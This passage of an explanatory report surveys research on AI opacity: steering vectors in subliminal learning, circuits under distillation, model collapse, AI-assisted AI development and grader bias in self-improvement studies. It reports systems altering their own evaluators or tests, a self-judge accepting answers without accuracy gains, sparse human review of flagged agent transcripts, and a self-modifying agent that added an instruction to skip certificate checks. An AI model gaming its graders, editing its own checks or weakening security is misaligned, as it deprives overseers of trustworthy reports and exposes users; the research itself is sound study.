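In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction to love cats shifted the teacher's activations on average. This average shift is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also measured how training shifted the student's activations relative to the original model. The two shifts pointed in similar directions and grew more alike as training continued.

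Blank and colleagues also tested whether the shift caused the behaviour. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the preference much more often. Resetting the student's activations along that one direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. The vectors helped predict which traits would pass on. Steering could not induce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

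This may give investigators a way to look for a trait that nobody suspects. They can calculate the student's vector by comparing the student with the model it started from, without knowing what the teacher liked. They would still have to work out what the vector does, for example by adding it to the original model and reading the answers.

More complex traits are harder to isolate. Dubiński and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. A student trained to copy the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, with all digits removed, explained 38%, while a linear formula fitted to the real data explained 27%. A student that saw only the tokens the teacher had picked learned none of the mapping.

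The tokens the teacher chose were enough to improve the student's letter counting. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

Dubiński and colleagues then searched for a single steering vector that would give the original model the same skills. On the random network, the best vector matched the student on familiar kinds of input, but its score dropped to 11% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 29% for the student. On letter counting, it reached only 48.8%. A student can therefore learn something from its teacher that a single direction in its activations does not capture. This does not show, however, that the skill is harder to find in the student than in the teacher, which had learned it in the ordinary way.

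### What distillation does to circuits

Subliminal learning concerns what a student can do or prefer. Researchers have also studied GPT-2, an early language model, and its student DistilGPT-2 to see whether distillation preserves or destroys the circuits behind those abilities. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million weights, while DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers and 82 million. DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2, so it did not learn from its teacher's outputs alone.

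Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, gave both models sentences containing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 among unrelated words, which the models had to continue with 4. To find the relevant circuit, they disabled one part of each network at a time, either a block of ordinary neurons or an *attention head*, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They disabled each part by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled sentences, and kept it in the circuit if performance fell by at least a fifth.

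The measure of performance was the *logit difference*, the gap between the network's raw scores for the right answer and for a chosen wrong one. GPT-2 averaged 6.12, which corresponds to the right answer being about 450 times as likely as the wrong one. DistilGPT-2 averaged 3.75, or about 43 times as likely. Disabling the circuit pushed both averages below zero, while disabling everything *except* the circuit lowered each by just under 20%.

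DistilGPT-2 has no counterpart to an early-layer head in GPT-2 that attends to earlier items in the sequence. The student also relied more heavily on fewer parts, some of which combined jobs that separate parts do in the teacher. Haskins and Adams found broadly similar changes in a pair of BERT models and in a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit with fewer parts gives a shorter diagram, but a part that does several jobs is harder to label, so it is not obvious which model is easier to understand.

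*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on two tasks for which other researchers had already mapped GPT-2's circuits. In one, the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In the other, it completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32.

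| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names: correct answers | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names: average logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Years: correct answers | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Years: probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

The student, DistilGPT-2, lost the circuit that handles names. Guessing between two names would give 50%, so its score of 35.2% means it systematically picked the wrong one. Of the 24 heads in GPT-2's circuit, 19 are in layers that DistilGPT-2 does not have, and no other head picked out the right name in their place. The circuit that handles years was still present, but in a different part of the model. A head in layer 4 of the student attended to the text in almost the same way as the teacher's comparison head in layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945.

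The two studies do not fully agree. Haskins and Adams also tried the names task on these models and reported the same kind of reorganisation as with numbers, whereas Faumi and Sumanathilaka found almost nothing left to reorganise. Both studies also compare a network with a much shallower one, so some of the differences between the networks may come from the shallower one having only six layers. A six-layer network trained on human text might show them too.

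With that caution, the results suggest that the student is different from its teacher rather than harder to understand. Someone who assumed that the explanation of GPT-2 also applied to DistilGPT-2 would be wrong about how the student handles names and would look for its year comparison in a layer that does not exist. But the same methods worked on the student, revealing where the comparison had moved and showing that the circuit for names was missing. The explanation of GPT-2 even helped, because researchers knew from it what kind of head to look for.

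The practical problem is the work of checking explanations again for every student. Developers can't tell from ordinary performance measures when this is necessary. For example, *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.54 in GPT-2 to 17.55 in DistilGPT-2 on a collection of children's stories. No one could tell from that increase that one circuit had moved while the other had disappeared. Some developers try to avoid the problem by designing distillation to transfer known mechanisms to the student.

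### Why model collapse is a separate problem

*Model collapse* is probably the best-known danger of training models on model outputs, and it is easy to confuse with growing opacity. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of a language model learns from the previous generation's text, the output becomes less diverse. Rare words and ideas disappear first, and the output may eventually stop resembling the original data.

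*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and never get a 2. If you build a new die from those results, it will never land on 2, and neither will any die built from its rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. After enough generations, only one face is left. Language models have the additional problem that each one fits its training data imperfectly.

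Keeping the original data in the training set changes the outcome. Suppose the original data is 60 rolls, ten for each face, and you add the ten new rolls, none of which is a 2. The share of 2s then falls from 10 in 60 to 10 in 70, or about 14%, whereas it would fall to zero if the new rolls replaced the old ones. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that adding synthetic data to the original data, rather than replacing it, keeps the error in later models bounded. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, conclude that the outcome depends on how each generation updates the last, not on the proportion of synthetic data alone.

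Model collapse changes what a model produces, whereas opacity concerns whether people can tell how or why the model produces it. A language model that gives the same answer to every question is predictable and may be useless, but it is not necessarily harder to explain than one whose answers vary. Conversely, successive models could keep producing equally diverse outputs while their internals became harder to interpret. A model's text might even look more orderly as collapse begins. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes two language models trained on their own outputs for ten generations. The compositionality of their text, roughly how regularly it builds complex meanings from simpler parts, first rose and then fell.

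### One interpretability measure over five generations

A direct test of the inheritance claim would apply the same interpretability measure to several successive generations of models and compare the results with those for models trained on human text. Few studies have done anything similar. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) tracks how far a model's internal representations drift between generations, but a representation can change a lot without becoming harder to understand.

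The closest study, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026), followed two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, over five generations. In each generation, the model produced about 5 million tokens and then trained only on them. Because any further training changes a model, the study included a control lineage that started from the same model and trained for equally long on new human text in each generation.

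They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They measured how accurately these features could rebuild the original activations and how many of them were active at once. They also ran 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic, using the one, two or five most informative features, or the whole dictionary. If the best few features are enough for a task, a person can say that a particular feature represents, for example, French.

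When Gupte and colleagues kept the original dictionary unchanged, it fit Pythia worse with each generation, relative to the control. In Gemma, the early layer they examined stayed largely stable, the middle layer drifted moderately and the late layer drifted a lot. Continuing to train the dictionary on the new model restored most of the lost fit. As with GPT-2's circuits, the tool still worked after an update, although the old explanation was out of date.

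In Pythia, one problem remained after the update. The few best features supported the classifications less well than in the control, and the gap grew over the generations, although the whole dictionary did about as well. The information was still there but spread over more features. Gupte and colleagues use a rotation to explain how this can happen. If one feature carries a signal of strength 1 and another carries none, rotating both axes by 45° gives each a signal of about 0.71 in size. The two together still contain all the information, so the reconstruction is just as accurate, but neither feature is as informative as the original one was.

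This is the best evidence so far that training on model outputs can make internals harder to read, but it is weak. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind after the update. Tests that removed selected features and checked the effect on classifiers gave mixed results in both models. The difference between Pythia and Gemma may not be due to size, because the numerical format used to train Gemma could have rounded away some of its smallest weight changes.

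The experiment also included only one lineage of each kind per model, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result. Gupte and colleagues adapted the old dictionary instead of training a new one from scratch, and a new one might have found better features. By the fifth generation, perplexity on human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times the control's for Gemma. A company would be unlikely to release a model that had deteriorated so much. The effect might be smaller, or absent, in a lineage that kept some human data in its training set.

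Each generation also continued from the previous one's weights. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of model collapse, distinguishes this design from one in which every generation restarts from the same base model and only the data changes. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the drift in Pythia and Gemma came from the text and how much came from repeatedly training the same weights. No published experiment appears to follow circuits through a chain of models, each distilled from the one before.

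## What do people stop understanding when AI helps to build the next AI?

A student model carries what it learned from its teacher in its own weights, where researchers can look for it. An earlier model that writes code, grades answers or chooses experiments for its successor may leave no such trace. People can then lose knowledge of how the successor was made and why it turned out as it did. It is hard to tell how much they have lost so far, because most published figures measure who does the work rather than what people still understand.

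### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from one company, Anthropic. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

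In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

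Anthropic derived these numbers from its own Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot examine. The numbers also measure how much work people delegate, not how well they understand it. After an AL4 task, the supervisor may know exactly what Claude did and why, or may have read only a summary.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the related question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. METR, an outside non-profit, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which staff still use mainly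 as a research assistant. Anthropic has not released the models responsible, so the public may know nothing about some of the models that helped to build a future product.

### More code than people can read

People can lose track of why code was written a certain way, even when the code is easy to read. For example, if an AI agent writes a data-cleaning script, anyone can see that the script drops every problem in which the change comes to zero. To find out why, they would need the agent's notes, if it kept any, or a colleague who had discussed the script with it. Human programmers often leave poor notes too, but other people can usually ask them why.

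In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a better guide to the reading load, because reviewers have to read unnecessary lines too. If, for example, engineers had spent a tenth of their time in 2024 reading one another's code, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take four fifths of their time. Anthropic does not publish how much of the code its staff read, but it calls human review a new bottleneck.

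A single project can have the same effect. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. Just reading the fixes, at fifteen minutes each, would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

Anthropic responds by having an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because human engineers had missed those bugs. But a check for defects doesn't explain why the code takes the approach it does, and the reviewer's approval may give people one more reason not to read the code.

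Some evidence points the other way. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025, but is now about equally good. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. This may be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, or because staff follow its work less closely. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, and no one has published a test of how well developers can explain the systems they supervise.

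Human attention has become scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic study in which, by August, employees' AI agents worked six times as many hours as the employees themselves. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. People therefore remain involved, since a waiting agent has not yet gone ahead without instructions.

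Much less human attention goes to checking agents for dangerous behaviour. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These monitors check for threats, so a harmless but unexplained choice of training data would not trigger an alarm.

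### What did the grader reward?

Recording scores is easier than interpreting them. If a model grades explanations of Mara's change for clarity, the log can contain every score without showing whether the model gave high scores to clear explanations or just to long ones.

Research on self-improvement often relies on such graders. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 34, the signal guiding improvement included a model's judgement, and in 20 it included the judgement of the system being improved. The paper also cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden test did not improve.

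Using a second grader to check the first one does not necessarily solve the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write the two scores as

training score = u + b + ε, and audit score = u + λb + ξ.

Here u is the true quality, b is the first grader's systematic bias, ε and ξ are random errors, and λ is how much of the bias the second grader shares. If the random errors average to zero, the audit overstates the improvement by λ times the increase in b.

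Suppose the true quality of a model's explanations rises by 2 points during training and the first grader's bonus for length rises by 8, so the training score rises by 10. If the second grader shares half the bias, its score rises by 6, which looks like independent confirmation of a large improvement. Only a grader that shares none of the bias (λ = 0) would show the real gain of 2.

Estimating λ requires a reference with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers, a panel of experts who largely agree, or a fixed set of labelled examples. For Mara's question, a program can check for the 8 but can't determine whether an explanation is clear. A judge from another company may not help either, because in the experiment with the hidden test, judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

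Anthropic also uses Claude to judge Claude. In one test, the company asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher's investigation had gone off course. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour whatever a model proposes. It might still share narrower preferences with the models it judges, which this check could not detect.

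Results become even harder to interpret when the standard changes during training. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system altered its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to control the changes. Without one, a rising score could mean that the answers improved or that the marking became more lenient.

### Methods that work for unknown reasons

Sometimes a change survives because of luck, so there is no reason to find. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens if a system tries a series of useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. With purely random variation in the scores, the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original system. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. For 99 changes, the expected number that the system keeps is

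1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If the random variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the reported score averages about 2.5 points above the original. A fresh test would show no gain, so trying to explain why the four surviving changes work would be a waste of time.

Real systems usually score every version on the same test questions, so the errors are not independent and the effect may be smaller. If the errors were identical for every version, no useless change would be accepted. But the calculation shows why a list of accepted changes can include useless ones, and why it matters whether someone tests the result on new tasks.

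People may not know why a method works, even when it clearly does. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model performed only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it performed as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

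People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The researchers might have predicted this if they had known exactly why the method worked. However, the failure does not show that the agents' work was unusually hard to understand, because methods that people invent also often fail at a larger scale. A better test would be to ask researchers to predict where human and AI methods will fail, and to compare how often they are right about each.

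### Readable code and saved ancestors

Automated research can also produce things that are much easier to inspect than a neural network. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's algorithm-discovery system, has a language model propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the versions that do well. Its output is source code, which people can read, run and take apart.

Suppose an automated search produced a training script that multiplies the step size by 0.7 after every 1,000 steps. Engineers may not know why the number is 0.7, but they can try 0.6 and 0.8, or delete the line. If the results stay the same, the search probably kept the line by chance. If the results get worse, the engineers have a reason to keep the line, though they still don't know why it helps. The search can also save every version it rejected, which human programmers seldom do.

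Saving earlier versions of an AI system can help developers find where a behaviour began. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps its earlier versions in an archive. If a late version behaves strangely, its developers can go back through its ancestors to find the first one that behaved the same way, then read what changed.

An experiment on a related system, Hyperagents, shows both the danger and the value of readable changes. In Hyperagents, one agent modifies a second agent that carries out tasks, and can also modify its own method of making improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers contaminated the system's test tasks with websites that had signed their own identity certificates. The first agent then added a permanent instruction to skip checking certificates.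 Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

The flaw therefore persisted, but because it was an instruction in plain language, a person could find it, trace it to the contaminated tasks and delete it. There is no such readable instruction when a preference for owls passes through lists of numbers. The advantage also disappears when the system changes its weights instead of its instructions, because the record of the change is then another list of numbers.

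Pu and colleagues argue that reviewers need to know what changed in each update and why the system accepted it. An archive is a good record of what changed, but often the only reason it records for accepting a change is that the score went up, which brings back the problem of the grader. If a system can edit its own logs or the procedure for undoing changes, even the record of what changed becomes unreliable.

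### Does the loss build up?

Whether small gaps in understanding add up over generations depends on how each generation's choices build on those of the one before. Suppose, for example, that people can explain 90% of the choices made in each generation, considered alone. If understanding a choice also requires understanding the earlier choices it builds on, the share understood after five generations is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If people examine each model afresh, the share stays at 90%.

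There are also cases in between. Suppose a proportion d of the choices rest on earlier ones. The understood share U in generation n is then

Uₙ = 0.9 × (1 − d + d × Uₙ₋₁), with U₀ = 1.

| Generation | All choices rest on earlier ones (d = 1) | Half do (d = 0.5) | None do (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% | 90% |

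With d = 0.5, the share levels off at about 82%. Understanding keeps falling towards zero only if every choice depends on earlier ones, which seems unlikely.

Opacity of development comes closest to the first column. Suppose the fifth model gives very short answers because its grader preferred them. The grader learned this preference from the scores of an earlier grader, which got it from a training set filtered by a still older model. A full explanation has to trace the preference through every step. But developers can avoid some of this tracing by running an experiment. If they train the fifth model with and without the preference for short answers and find that users do better with it, they have a good reason to keep it, wherever it came from.

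Opacity of internals fits the last column better. Researchers found DistilGPT-2's circuit for comparing years by examining the model itself, without needing a complete account of how its teacher had learned to compare them. Opacity of reasoning also starts afresh with each answer. In both cases, the chain of earlier systems matters again if people rely on an AI tool to do the examining, because they then need reasons to trust the tool, and those reasons may depend on how it was built.

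Nobody has measured the 90% or the value of d for a real lineage. The rate could fall as the volume of AI work grows, or rise if better tools let people explain old choices that had puzzled them.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders know far less about a company's models than its own staff do, and they now know less about the leading models than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the most capable models as the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the systems that took the most resources to build. In Burrell's terms, this is secrecy, so it doesn't show that the developers themselves understand less.

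Recursive development gives companies a new motive for secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. By this reasoning, companies have a stronger case for hiding a technique the more it helps AI to build AI.

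Access to the redacted evidence would not remove all of the uncertainty, because METR found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could learn what the staff know, but they could not recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

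### What studies of self-improvement leave untested

Researchers who publish their work are more open than the companies, but they often leave out the tests that would show why a system improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng audited 90 studies posted up to 17 October 2026, comparing each study's claims with its reported tests.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Studies that report the test |
|---|---|---|
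| The final system is better | Tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Separate tests at several rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| The process works repeatedly | Separate tests of at least two complete reruns | 20 of 90 |
| The method of improvement has itself become better | Old and new methods applied to the same starting system with equal resources | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |

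The last claim is the one specific to recursion, and it is the hardest to establish because the system and the method used to improve it both change. Suppose the old and new methods would each add 0.1 points to system A and 0.8 to system B. If someone observes the old method only on A and the new one only on B, the new method looks eight times as effective, although the two are equally good.

The remedy is to give both methods the same starting point. In a test of one system, MetaRSI, its developers improved one copy with the original method and an identical copy with the updated method. The original method added 4.9 points and the updated method added 7.2. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper instead compares a run in which the method could change with one in which it stayed fixed. This tests whether letting the method change helps over a whole run, but not whether a later version of the method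 beats an earlier one from the same starting point.

The audit includes only studies that use the term "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, so it is not a sample of what happens inside AI companies. It also counts any unreported test as missing, even if the researchers ran it.

An AI assistant also did the first round of coding. When a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, their codes differed 177 times, and a third reader who did not know which answers were whose sided with the person in 174 of those cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of self-described self-improvement studies tested on unused tasks, compared with 60% in the full audit, and 14% had separately tested reruns, compared with 22%. No person checked most of the other codes one by one, so the full audit probably overstates the evidence that the final systems are better.

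These practices show no sign of getting worse. Of the studies posted since 1 September 2026, 25% tested at least two reruns, compared with 15% of the earlier ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 26 earlier studies.

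## How is the opacity of a model's internals measured?

Researchers have no accepted measure of how opaque a model's internals are, so they measure narrower things, such as whether people can predict when a neuron will respond, or how much of a model's performance a proposed circuit accounts for. These scores depend on the method of explanation as well as the model. A neuron may score low because it does something that people find hard to grasp, or because the method missed a simple pattern. The problem is worse when researchers compare generations of models, because the methods change along with the models.

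### Asking people to predict a neuron

The most direct test is to show people what a neuron responds to and see whether they can predict its behaviour. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this for nine image-recognition networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, roughly the equivalent of a neuron, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. For example, someone who noticed that the strongly activating images all contained wheels would pick the new image with a wheel. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

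More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed every quality check. With photographs as the examples, people were right about 80% of the time for each network. Units were no easier to interpret in larger networks, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, or in networks trained on 400 million images instead of 1 million. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored lower, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

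The 80% score overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, using slightly less extreme images from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, and the scores dropped sharply. When the examples were artificial images generated to activate the unit, the scores fell almost to chance. People could often recognise what activates a unit most strongly without knowing how it responds to other images.

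These results are from 2023 and cover networks that are small by current standards. Repeating the test on a large language model would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, testing a model with 2 million neurons would cost about $7 million. The test also measures one unit at a time, so a network that represents features as directions across many neurons would score badly even if each direction had a simple meaning.

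### Explanations that models write and score

AI models can explain neurons and predict their activations much more cheaply than people can. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and write a short explanation, such as "words for money". GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated predictions score about 0.

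Suppose the neuron's real activations on "She paid 20 euros today" are 0, 0, 2, 8 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the two is 0.97, even though the predictions leave out the small response to "20".

Most real scores were far lower. OpenAI's web summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. It also states that the technique "works poorly for larger models", possibly because later layers are harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), states that scores plummet as the explained model grows.

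This is evidence that larger models are harder to explain, but it comes from only one method, which explains individual neurons. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised the directions for this score, so the comparison is biased in their favour.

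The score also depends on the explainer model, and a larger one produced slightly better explanations. If a laboratory scored every new model with its latest explainer, improvements in the explainer could hide that the models were becoming harder to explain. Holding the explainer fixed avoids this, but then the score may fall only because an old explainer cannot recognise what a newer model has learned.

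An explanation can also predict a neuron's activations well but miss its causal role, meaning how it affects the rest of the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which Chen (2026) cites for this point in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proposed a stricter test. The model completes sentences such as "The year after 1999 is", and the experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with its value from a sentence about another year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change.

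Chen found a more basic flaw in the test data. In a common test called *fuzzing*, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, stores 17-token passages cut around the point where the feature is most active, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the passages that activate the feature. Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 features from GPT-2, where guessing would score 0.5, the rule scored 0.979 and the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838.

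Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks on the non-activating passages were in random places, the rule's score would drop to 0.880 and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. However, a rule that only counts the marks, wherever they are, scored 0.969. The position of the marks suggested the wrong answer in only a few cases, and the language models rarely gave that answer. They may therefore have based their judgments on the explanations, but their scores are not evidence of this, because a rule that ignores the explanations would have scored higher.

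In a fairer test, Chen cut passages at random places and had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right explanations, and 0.013 when it read explanations of other features. The gap between the two correlations is better evidence that the explanations are informative than a high score alone. The result comes from one single-author preprint, but anyone can add the same control to their own test.

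Even with a sound test, chance affects which features look interpretable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the texts, the random sample of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanations. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation in prediction scores, while the design of the tool that found the features accounted for less than 7%. On three of the four measures, the ten best features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another.

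Averages over many features vary less, but still too much to compare results from different papers. The average prediction score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on which collection of texts the researchers used. If one paper reported 0.70 for an old model and another reported 0.60 for its successor, the choice of texts could explain the whole difference.

### Do neurons become harder to read as models grow?

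An average over all neurons can also hide a split between neurons that become clearer and those that don't. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for such a split in language models of up to 30 billion weights and image models of up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through two independently trained models and matched the neurons whose activations rose and fell together. They called a pair *Rosetta neurons* if each neuron was the other's closest match.

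Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew roughly in proportion to N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share is about 40% as large. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend, so the growth does not simply come from having more neurons.

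The Rosetta neurons also became more specific as models grew. In language models, each one's output concentrated on fewer tokens, while the other neurons remained unselective. As an image model grew, GPT-5.4 classified more of the Rosetta neurons and fewer of the others as responding to a single coherent feature. Dravid and colleagues could use one neuron in a 6.9-billion-weight language model to pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly.

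Dravid and colleagues explain the split as a competition for space. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature falls in proportion to 1/r^β, with β greater than 1, and that a network has a limited budget for keeping features separate. Making a blurred feature cleaner helps more than making a clean one cleaner still. The best allocation gives feature r a clarity of

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1,

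for features more important than a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), so an α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. As the network grows, features above the cutoff become clearer and a few more join them, but the network also stores many new features that remain mixed.

If this is right, people could find more clear neurons in a larger model and still understand a smaller share of it, so it is too simple to say that larger models are harder to read. The older studies scored neurons drawn from the whole network, so a growing minority of clear ones might not have raised the average. But Rosetta neurons are an imperfect guide to how much of a model people can explain, because two networks can share a neuron that nobody understands, and a feature can be clear as a direction without having its own neuron.

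Other methods work better on larger models. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes small add-on networks that help a model describe its own activations. Across four Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the descriptions kept improving after the models' knowledge of the topics had levelled off. This suggests that more of the information became accessible as the models grew, although naming the topic of an activation is much easier than explaining a computation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), interpretability scores also improved with computing power, but those models had a special component to make them readable.

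### Scoring a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem of mixed neurons by searching for directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a list x of a model's activations and turns it into a longer list h, in which most entries are 0. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), and x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Each entry in h is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. In the toy network with five features arranged in a pentagon, feature 3 at full strength produces the activations −0.81 and 0.59. An ideal sparse autoencoder would turn these two numbers into the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

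In the basic design, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The columns of W_D have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without switching off any features.

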